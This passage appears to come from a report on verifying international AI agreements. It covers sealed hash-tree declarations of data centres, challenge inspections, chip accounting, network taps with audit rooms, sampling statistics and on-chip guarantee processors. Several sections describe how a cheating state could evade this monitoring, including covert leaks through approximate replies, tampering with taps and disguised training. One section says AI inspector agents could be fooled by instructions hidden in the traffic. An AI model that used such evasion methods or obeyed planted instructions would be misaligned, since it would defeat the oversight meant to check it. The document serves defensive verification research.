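Here r and r′ are secret random numbers that A picks afresh for each entry, and n is a nonce from B that shows the entry is new. B probably knows where most of A's data centres are, and without the random numbers it could test each location in turn.

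A then builds a tree of hashes like the one in a transparency log. The smallest tree of this kind that holds 40 entries has 64 leaves, so A fills the other 24 with padded entries that read "no site". A signs the tree's final hash, called the root, and gives it to B. The root is 256 bits long and fits on a slip of paper, and B cannot even tell from it how many sites A has.

Some months later, A agrees to open site 17. It sends B the outer layer of the entry, the random number r, and six companion hashes. B computes the leaf and combines it with the companion hashes in order.

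| Step | Companion hash stands for | Result covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaf 18 | Leaves 17–18 |
| 2 | Leaves 19–20 | Leaves 17–20 |
| 3 | Leaves 21–24 | Leaves 17–24 |
| 4 | Leaves 25–32 | Leaves 17–32 |
| 5 | Leaves 1–16 | Leaves 1–32 |
| 6 | Leaves 33–64 | Leaves 1–64 |

If the last result equals the root, the entry was in A's list from the beginning. B learns nothing about the other 39 sites. Shortly before an inspection, A opens the inner layer too, and the inspectors compare the chips in the building with the declared numbers.

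Rival states may not trust each other's hash functions. A state could exploit a weakness in a function by preparing two versions of an entry that have different chip counts but the same hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side nominate a function and that the parties combine the two so that the result is secure as long as either function is. For example, China might nominate SM3, its national standard, and the United States might nominate SHA-3.

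A's list will also go out of date, since companies regularly build data centres and replace chips. A could commit to a new list every quarter and sign each commitment together with a hash of the previous one. This would bind A to its whole history of declarations, although B would still see only the entries that A had opened.

### Correct entries and missing ones

The six hashes prove that site 17 was in the original list, but not that the list is complete. If A owns 45 large data centres but lists only 40, all 40 will still pass this check.

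Inspections of listed sites test only whether the entries are accurate, and they do this much better if A does not choose the order. Suppose A has told B that there are 40 sites, four entries are false and B inspects eight. If chance picks the eight, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%

If A picks them, the probability is zero, because A can pick eight true ones. Philippe and colleagues expect a state to prefer starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a compromise for missile silos. A publicly available random number generator selects which silos the state must show to be empty, so neither side controls the choice.

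A could also move surplus chips away by truck before the inspectors arrive. In the North Korean plan, the state promises not to move its weapons between sites, satellites monitor for movement, and inspectors tag what they find. Satellites would probably help less with chips, because a truck carrying servers looks like any other. Tags and declared serial numbers seem more useful, since they would at least stop A from presenting the same chips at two sites.

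### The challenge inspection

B may suspect that A has an undeclared data centre, for example because a large new substation has appeared beside a warehouse. B then needs A to say whether the site is on the sealed list. With the 64-leaf tree, A can prove that a site is on the list by opening its leaf, but can prove that a site is absent only by opening all 64 leaves.

Philippe and colleagues solve this by giving every point on a map its own leaf, which contains a commitment either to a site or to the statement that nothing is there. Their grid for North Korea has 151,200 points about a mile apart, which can be numbered with 18 binary digits. A grid with the same spacing over mainland China would have roughly eight million points and need 24 digits. An ordinary laptop could build that tree within minutes, and A could open any one point with 24 companion hashes.

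A challenge would then go as follows:

1. B gives A the coordinates of the suspected site.
2. A opens the leaf for that point.
3. If the leaf contains a data centre, A has declared it, and the two sides schedule an ordinary inspection for later.
4. If the leaf reads "no site", A has to let inspectors in to show that the place is not a large AI data centre.

If the inspectors find thousands of AI chips in step 4, B has A's signed commitment that there was nothing there. A cannot claim that it had declared the site but not yet opened the entry. A could refuse entry, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already allows inspectors' governments to presume the worst.

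The risk of being caught gives A a reason to make its list complete. The strength of that reason depends on B's ability to name the right place, and the escrow does not help B find it. If B has a 30% chance of noticing any given hidden site, A is more likely than not to get away with hiding one.

Challenges can also expose secrets on both sides. B reveals something about its intelligence sources each time it names a location. A may have to admit foreign inspectors to a building that has nothing to do with AI but contains other secrets, and B could name such buildings on purpose. States therefore bargain over the number of inspections. Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were based on how much doubt each government was willing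 to accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspections most.

An AI challenge would also have to be quick. Daley points out that if the inspectors arrive after A has trained a model and copied it elsewhere, B gets information but no warning.

### Four things to verify

A complete and accurate list of data centres is only part of what B needs. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals:

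1. A's declared models and their outputs came about in the way A says.
2. Those models, data and code have the required properties, such as a score below 20 on a danger test.
3. A's known data centres are not also doing undeclared work.
4. A has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that it could use together.

B needs all four. A could run honest tests on a harmless model while training a dangerous one in the same building, which would violate the third, or in a different building, which would violate the fourth. The enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier mainly help with the second. The first and third depend on evidence of what a declared cluster ran. The escrow helps with the fourth and gives inspectors the list of buildings they need for the third.

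Meeting all four would still not show that the rules are good. Baker and colleagues set aside whether a limit on computing operations or a test score reduces the danger, and they consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

### How well could B find a hidden data centre?

A meter on a declared machine records nothing about undeclared machines, so B needs other evidence of whether they exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists the burden of proving a negative among the main challenges of the field. Several kinds of evidence are available, but none is enough alone.

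| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips should exist | Smuggling, and chips that A makes itself |
| Electricity use | A large, steady load | Other industries have large loads too |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | Cannot count chips indoors |
| Intelligence | Possibly anything, including plans | B may be unable to show its evidence |
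| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | What insiders know | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |

Chip records look the most promising because few companies can make advanced chips. B would compare two totals:

unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

If A should have a million chips and the records are off by 1%, 10,000 chips could be missing without anyone being sure of it. That is enough for a large-scale cluster by Baker and colleagues' definition. But the cluster would take ten times as long as 100,000 of the same chips to do the same training, so a 1% error is more tolerable if the agreement concerns only the very largest training runs. Daley warns that it may become less tolerable, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing.

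The records are also getting harder to compile. American companies' sales figures do not cover the chips that China makes for itself. Only China could supply accurate totals for those chips, so B would be checking one Chinese declaration against another. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it built up its own supply. Chinese organisations have also rented chips in data centres abroad, and Daley notes that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

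Power use and satellite images work best for large, purpose-built sites. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 10,000 chips need about 15 megawatts, which a factory might also use. A satellite can confirm that an open missile silo is empty, but it cannot see inside a data centre. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the less robust methods and treat them as a supplement.

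They rate national intelligence and whistleblower programmes higher but say it is unclear how effective either is. B needs no permission to spy, and spying is the most likely source of the coordinates for a challenge. But a third country would find it hard to judge a claim based on secret sources. A whistleblower programme needs little new technology. Its value depends on how many people A has to let into the secret and how loyal they are. A hidden cluster needs builders, electricians and engineers as well as researchers, so A would have to keep many people quiet, although an authoritarian state may be able to do so.

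Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states could eventually combine several independent methods so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. The Oxford report, which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, also concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These are judgements about what is feasible, and nobody has yet tested a full system against a state trying to hide a data centre. B would probably find a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but it seems much less likely to find 10,000 in an old factory.

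### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, are still far from exchanging sealed lists. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The last official AI talks had taken place two years earlier (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*).

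In September the two leaders met in Washington and agreed to hold the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese text). Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

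Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Tools for declaring data centres would not help much to verify this promise, because the evidence of compliance lies inside each side's military command. In early December the leaders were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

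The dialogue and the incident channel agreed in September have no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that they are better judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

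Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China may see a proposal for compute declarations as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it has hesitated to accept the openness that arms control requires. An escrow would partly address the concern about openness, because China could commit to a list without revealing it, but it would not address the suspicion of containment. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). A state that is trying to catch up may also not want to certify how far behind it is.

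Kimmel also recalls a 2015 agreement in which both countries promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of" giving their companies an advantage. The agreement did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The number of chips in a building is a much better subject for an agreement because inspectors can count the chips.

Experts from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other American, Chinese and international researchers. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into checkable claims, and discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, the first would rely on people and institutions that examine evidence, the second on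 technical proofs about particular claims, and the third on monitoring of chips and data centres. A sealed declaration would need all three, because it takes mathematics to keep the list from being changed, inspectors to check it, and chip records to help show what is missing.

Shih and colleagues stress that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need further research and testing. Their paper shows that researchers on both sides can agree on a set of options, but it does not commit either government to anything.

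### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

The hardest objection to any such agreement comes from research on older weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency needed to assure one side can make the other less secure. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), satellites and AI can improve monitoring but still make an agreement harder to reach if the information they collect also gives a military advantage.

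Daley argues that AI turns this trade-off into a loop:

1. A fears that B will learn secrets from the monitoring, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, B is less sure that A is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in B's own government use this doubt to demand stricter monitoring.
4. Stricter monitoring makes A more afraid of spying, and the loop starts again.

Better AI makes each step riskier for A, because a system that can spot a violation in the data can also find things that B was not meant to learn. Repeated confirmations that A is complying, even with no other detail, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The chip counts of 40 data centres would show how much computing power A could mobilise in a crisis. A also has to consider what B's future systems might extract from data that B stores today.

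The best reply is that cryptography can assure B without exposing A's data. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that under a US-China treaty, one state can run agreed code on its private data and the other can check the result without seeing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that a state's warheads stay within treaty limits while the details remain secret. A could likewise prove that the chips in all 40 entries of its sealed list add up to less than an agreed limit, without opening any entry. One yes-or-no answer every quarter for ten years would give B at most 40 bits of information.

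This reply seems right about declared sites, and it breaks the loop at the first step. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, under stated assumptions. He doubts that the limit would hold for a whole monitoring system, because a hostile state could combine the answers with power data, satellite images and hiring patterns. But B can collect most of that data without an agreement, so the risk should be judged by how much the 40 bits add to what B can already learn.

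The reply is much weaker for undeclared sites. A proof about the total on A's list covers only the chips A listed, and it would be just as valid if A had left out five data centres. To check for undeclared sites, B has to send inspectors into buildings, and cryptography cannot control what they notice there. A can limit the exposure by letting them check whether a building contains thousands of AI chips without showing them what the chips are doing. Some exposure will remain, and some inspections will take place at sites that A had good reason to keep private.

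Daley also doesn't estimate how strong each step of the loop is. If every round of demands is smaller than the one before, the two sides will settle on something. To make this more likely, Daley proposes that the parties measure in advance what each monitoring method reveals beyond the claim it is meant to check, give the inspected side records of how the other handled its data, and accept demands for more access only when tests support them. The nearest precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions before there was a treaty that could use them. Its work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

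## Checking what a declared data centre ran

Inspectors who visit site 17 can count A's chips, but the count does not show whether A used them last month to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, B has to check the computations, which involve A's model weights and its customers' private messages.

An enclave could do the checking if both states trusted its maker, but rivals are unlikely to, especially since researchers extracted signing keys from current chips in 2025. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that does not need a chip trusted by both sides. Naci Cankaya published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, as a working draft for experts to check for mistakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al.,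 2026) specifies one part in detail, the device that records traffic at the edge of a data centre. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete system.

Suppose A and B have agreed to run only approved models in their data centres, and not to use those models for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

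### One request, from question to verdict

A customer sends a question to a model at site 17, where a group of a few hundred AI chips handles it. Guards and sensors make sure the group is connected to the outside only through certain optical fibres.

1. The question arrives over a fibre, and the reply leaves the same way. An optical splitter copies both to a network tap, a recording device that B supplied.
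2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, hashes each group and signs the hash. It does not separate this customer's question from the rest of the traffic.
3. The signed hashes travel to B over another fibre with a splitter, so A receives them too. A's own device recomputes the hashes from A's copy of the traffic. Both sides store them and note when they arrived.
4. A keeps the original traffic on site and writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes contains.
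5. Weeks later, B picks some hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link to a sealed audit room in A's building.
6. A brings in the matching originals, their manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. At least three computers, supplied by A, B and a third party, work separately. Each checks the originals against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the results with the rules.
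8. If the verdicts agree, the room sends both sides a short message in an agreed format. When nothing is wrong, the message may contain only the hashes that B asked about.

B never receives the question, the reply or the model. It learns that they exist, roughly when they passed the tap, and whether the sampled ones broke the rules.

If A cannot produce an original that matches its hash, A fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different reply, A may have described the calculation wrongly, the equipment may have failed, or A may have run a different calculation from the one it claimed. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict is released from the room. The last two outcomes lead to an investigation.

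The computers can easily check whether a model is on the approved list, but deciding whether a reply served a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" for this. A could try to fool them by hiding instructions in the traffic, and how well they would resist such tricks is an open research question. But A must keep the originals, so B can recheck old records later with better software, and A cannot know today what that software will detect.

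B could also try to guess the text behind the hashes, as with hashed Social Security numbers. Many services send a reply one token at a time, and a typical model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to recover meaningful text up to about seven tokens long. Hashing 100 packets together makes the text far too long to guess.

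### Glass in place of a shared chip

B built the tap, which reads everything that passes through it, so A needs to be sure that it sends out only hashes. B needs to be sure that A has not tampered with the tap. Neither can confirm this by inspecting the chips inside. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

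An optical splitter is much easier to inspect. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together so that light from one passes into both. It contains no electronics or software, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. A one-way link is almost as simple, with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, so the receiving end has nothing to transmit with.

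These parts let each side check the other's machines without trusting them.

| Possible cheat | How the other side catches or prevents it |
|---|---|
| B's tap sends A's secrets disguised as hashes | A gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| B's tap hides a message in the timing or colour of its light | A's device receives the hashes and sends them on with its own laser, at times that A controls |
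| A's device changes a hash while sending it on | The tap's signature no longer matches, and a splitter shows the tap what A's device sent |
| A drops some of the hashes | The tap can sign a running summary of all hashes so far, so B notices the gap |
| A hides data in spare fields of the network packets | A filter overwrites those fields with random numbers that neither side chose |

The random numbers in the last row come from a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the filter combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. A fixed, predictable value would be simpler, but it could let outsiders hijack the connections.

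The first row seems to have a gap. A can recompute the hashes but not the signatures, because only the tap has the private key. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same text, so a dishonest tap could hide a few bits in its choice of signature. To prevent this, the tap would need a method that allows only one valid signature for each text.

The glass protects only the fibres. A owns the building and could try to send data out by radio, sound or the power cables. Cankaya thinks practical defences can keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, but not stop them altogether. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the building, while a page of text would take less than half a minute. So the defences could stop A from secretly moving a large model out, but probably not from secretly asking it short questions.

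The audit room needs stricter protection because B's programmable computers handle A's weights and customer data there, and leaking even a few bits might matter. The room may need only about three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

### What the taps cost

The recording equipment looks cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the replies from a data centre with 200,000 AI chips come to about 600 gigabits per second, and then allows for 100 times as much traffic. Taps for that amount would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each:

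150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

This is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Taps on the links inside a data centre cost more because those links carry far more data. Cankaya estimates their cost at 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's cost for the storage network (roughly $28–47 million for a site like Colossus 1) and 0.2–1.5% for the optical links between AI chips (roughly $19–140 million).

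A also has to store the originals. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips working at full capacity would send out about 1.26 million terabytes a year. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. Their estimate assumes a very wasteful data format, so the real figure should be lower.

The $885,000 covers only materials. Engineering, guards, shielding against radio leaks and the audit room would together probably cost far more than the taps. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

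### What 300 clean checks prove

Let f be the share of records that break the rules. If B checks n records at random, and each check always recognises a violation, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records break the rules, the probability that 300 checks find at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. So if all 300 checks are clean, B can be 95% confident that f is below about 1%. More generally, after n clean checks, B can be 95% confident that f is below about 3/n.

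| Clean checks | With 95% confidence, f is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

B needs the same number of checks to get the same assurance about a data centre with ten thousand chips as about one with a million. But if the inspector agents recognise only half of all violations, B needs about 600 clean checks instead of 300.

Sampling works well against cheating that goes on for a long time. If A breaks the rules in one record in 10,000, checking 300 records a day has only a 3% chance of catching a violation on any given day, but a chance of more than 99.99% over a year.

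Checking a random sample of records works badly against a single important violation. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. Suppose that on one day A uses an approved model for 1,000 forbidden requests, perhaps to plan one cyberattack. If B checks 10,000 of that day's records, it has a 0.06% chance of finding at least one of the forbidden requests. B would have to check about 51 million records to have a 95% chance.

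Even 1% of a large site's capacity can matter. At a site with 200,000 chips, that is 2,000 chips. If each carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, together they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risks.

The formula also covers only work that left a record. A could train a model inside the building and send nothing out until training was finished. The taps at the edge are meant to stop A from getting the results out unnoticed, but they cannot show that no hidden work took place.

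### A cheat who wants to stay hidden

The design assumes that A and B are covert adversaries, a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Covert adversaries will cheat if they expect to get away with it, but do not want to be caught. With p as the chance of detection, C as the cost to A of being caught and G as what A gains by cheating, B's checks deter A if

p × C > G

This makes B's task easier, because B does not have to make cheating impossible. A secret attack on the monitoring has to go unnoticed every time. If A smashed B's tap, B would notice that the hashes had stopped. A would have to make the tap keep producing hashes that looked right and would pass later audits.

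For the 1,000 forbidden requests, though, p is only 0.06%, so A's loss from being caught would have to be about 1,700 times its gain from the violation to deter it. The loss may be that large if a minor violation could wreck an important treaty, but this is unlikely if the violation would give A a lasting military advantage. A state that expects to win soon may also not be deterred by the prospect of being caught a year later.

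As Cankaya acknowledges, a state in A's position could also build a copy of the monitoring system and secretly test attacks on it until one worked reliably. B's best protection is to use several different kinds of check, so that A has to defeat all of them at once.

### Telling a fault from a fraud

Deterrence depends on B being able to show that A cheated. If a rerun does not match the record, the cause may be fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A has less to fear from being caught if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats all malfunctions as violations.

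Suppose harmless faults cause a mismatch in one check in 10,000, and B makes 10,000 checks a day. B will find about one mismatch a day even if A is honest. If A's cheating adds another mismatch a day, B should find about 28 in two weeks instead of 14. That difference is clear, but B still would not know which mismatches were fraudulent.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing on a series of steps in which A reveals more and more until both sides can settle the cause of a mismatch. But if A plans to cheat later, it can make its machines look unreliable during the tests so that B expects many mismatches. B could guard against this by running the same tests on its own machines.

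Faults can also leak information. B's computer in the audit room could deliberately give a wrong verdict, which would block the agreed message and so reveal one bit of information about A's data to B. A and B would therefore have to agree on how many faults to allow before either side can demand an investigation.

If the investigation is inconclusive, the last resort is to turn off the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this reliable because every chip would be in a monitored building where the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. They looked only at technical feasibility. A shutdown would also deprive A of an expensive data centre, and B might be tempted to create doubts in order to force one.

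### Repeating a calculation exactly

Mismatches are common even when A is honest, unless the audit room can reproduce A's calculations bit for bit, including the rounding. A rounding difference sometimes changes a word in the reply.

Cankaya argues that A can make its replies repeatable by recording five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how A divided the model among the chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips handled together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and A can log it as a single number. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in software that does not need the original type of chip. The software is still slow, which matters less if B checks only a small sample.

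If the audit room accepted approximately correct replies, A could hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one of the best approximate methods would let A hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, so A could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which A controls every reply, but it is still by far the largest leak they found that passes through the tap.

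The reruns need fast AI chips, and B may not trust any that are available. B can have an untrusted fast chip run the model on the inputs, then use a small, simple device that B does trust to compare the output with the reply that A claims. The fast chip cannot fake a match because it never receives A's claimed reply.

### Training runs

Training is harder to check than a single reply, which takes seconds and can be rerun on its own. A training run may last for months, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. To check one stretch, the audit room needs the saved weights from its beginning, all the data used in it and the exact arrangement of chips. The rerun must then produce the weights that A saved at the end of the stretch.

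Suppose A saves its weights 1,000 times during a run and secretly trains on forbidden data in one of the 1,000 stretches between saves. If B picks 300 stretches at random, it has a 30% chance of including that one, and checking them means repeating 30% of the run in the audit room. Checking 300 single replies takes almost no computation by comparison.

Exact repetition is also harder to achieve. *OVIG* (2026) describes bit-for-bit replay as difficult to use with training software tuned for speed. Some earlier methods accept a rerun if its final weights are close enough to the recorded ones, but an attacker can exploit that margin, particularly when the rerun covers a long stretch of training. OVIG instead compares gradients, the adjustments that each training step makes to the weights, and allows only about as much difference as honest reruns on other hardware produce. This could expose large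 changes to a training run, but any tolerance leaves room for small ones, and a state would have more time and skill to find changes that pass than a dishonest cloud company would.

The taps may also miss most of the traffic. During training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other but very little with the outside world. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single group, and Cankaya points out that a leading developer's entire training run could take place inside one such group, where taps on the links between groups would miss it. Inside many racks, the chips communicate over copper wires, and a passive splitter cannot copy the signals they carry.

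B therefore needs a way to check for work that sends no data past a tap. One option is to fill a machine's free memory with random data, then require the machine to return randomly chosen pieces within a short deadline. The random data leaves no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes, and filling the disks takes hours.

Electricity use can also provide evidence of what a data centre ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including during training hidden among declared customer requests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use. But nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work,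 as a cheating state would.

In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya calls checking replies and checking training "different beasts" and suggests starting with replies. Until methods for checking training are ready, B would have to rely on audits of finished models. Such an audit can test what a model does, but would be a poor way to enforce a limit on the computing used to train it.

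### A trusted processor on every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* puts the monitor beside each AI chip instead of at the edge of the building. A second processor checks all the instructions and data going to and from the chip, and a sealed enclosure protects it. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. According to Ansari, such a processor could attest to the number of operations, the hashes of the training data, and even the absence of certain operations.

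The processor has three advantages over taps. It can monitor training that never leaves a group of chips. It can also block forbidden work, whereas a tap only helps B discover the work later. For a single run that matters, prevention is much more valuable than a statistical bound. Finally, the processor stays with the chip. If A moves chips to an undeclared building, B's taps are useless, but a processor that needs a regularly renewed licence could stop the chips from working there. Better taps would not provide either of the last two benefits.

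The main drawback is that both states would have to trust the same processor. Its designers recommend open-source components so that anyone can check the design, but a published design does not show what the factory made. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A flaw in the processor could also defeat the monitoring on every chip at once. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much the processor would slow the AI chip.

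Ansari's April 2026 review rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. It includes the guarantee processor but not network taps, so this section relies on Cankaya's account for the readiness of taps.

| | Taps and audit room | Processor on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Weeks or months is Cankaya's target | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years for wide use |
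| Supply chain | Each side trusts its own computers, and both inspect the optical parts | Both sides trust one processor and its enclosure |
| Readiness | Most parts are on sale, but nobody has tested them together against a state | Requires R&D |
| Existing AI chips | Can monitor them as they are | New or modified hardware |
| Guards | Needed around the clock | Fewer, if the enclosure is strong enough |

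Ansari takes the years in the right-hand column from an earlier estimate for on-chip metering. If a leading chipmaker started now, processors with this feature would not be in wide use before about 2032. Their designers are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early versions may compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

Cankaya's target of weeks or months also seems too optimistic. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trades, and Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt has dozens of them, but a trader is a much weaker opponent than a government. Nobody has built the packet filter in the simple, software-free form that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. The two states would also have to agree on guards, what the audit room may reveal and how to handle faults. *Beyond Training* (2026), which applies Ansari's scale to checks on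 models in use, defines its top rating as commercial availability, not completeness for governance. Likewise, the commercial use of taps does not show that they are complete for governance.

Specialists seem to lean towards equipment outside the chip as the first step. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop on verifying AI treaties mostly favoured add-on devices and a sealed group of computers for the checking. This is fairly weak evidence because Cankaya works on such devices. The engineering company Amodo Design is developing some of the equipment, but its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks governments and companies which claims they most need to check, because some tools work for only one kind of claim.

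A and B can combine approaches. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the four with checks on the chip also include checks outside it. *Verification for International AI Governance* also combines narrow-purpose hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified.

Ansari warns that the opportunity for control through hardware is shrinking. It depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and the guarantee processors may not be ready before that changes. Taps depend less on this concentration because they can record traffic from any company's chips. It therefore seems sensible to install taps first and begin developing the processors now. In the meantime, B would still need reliable chip records to look for buildings that A never declared.
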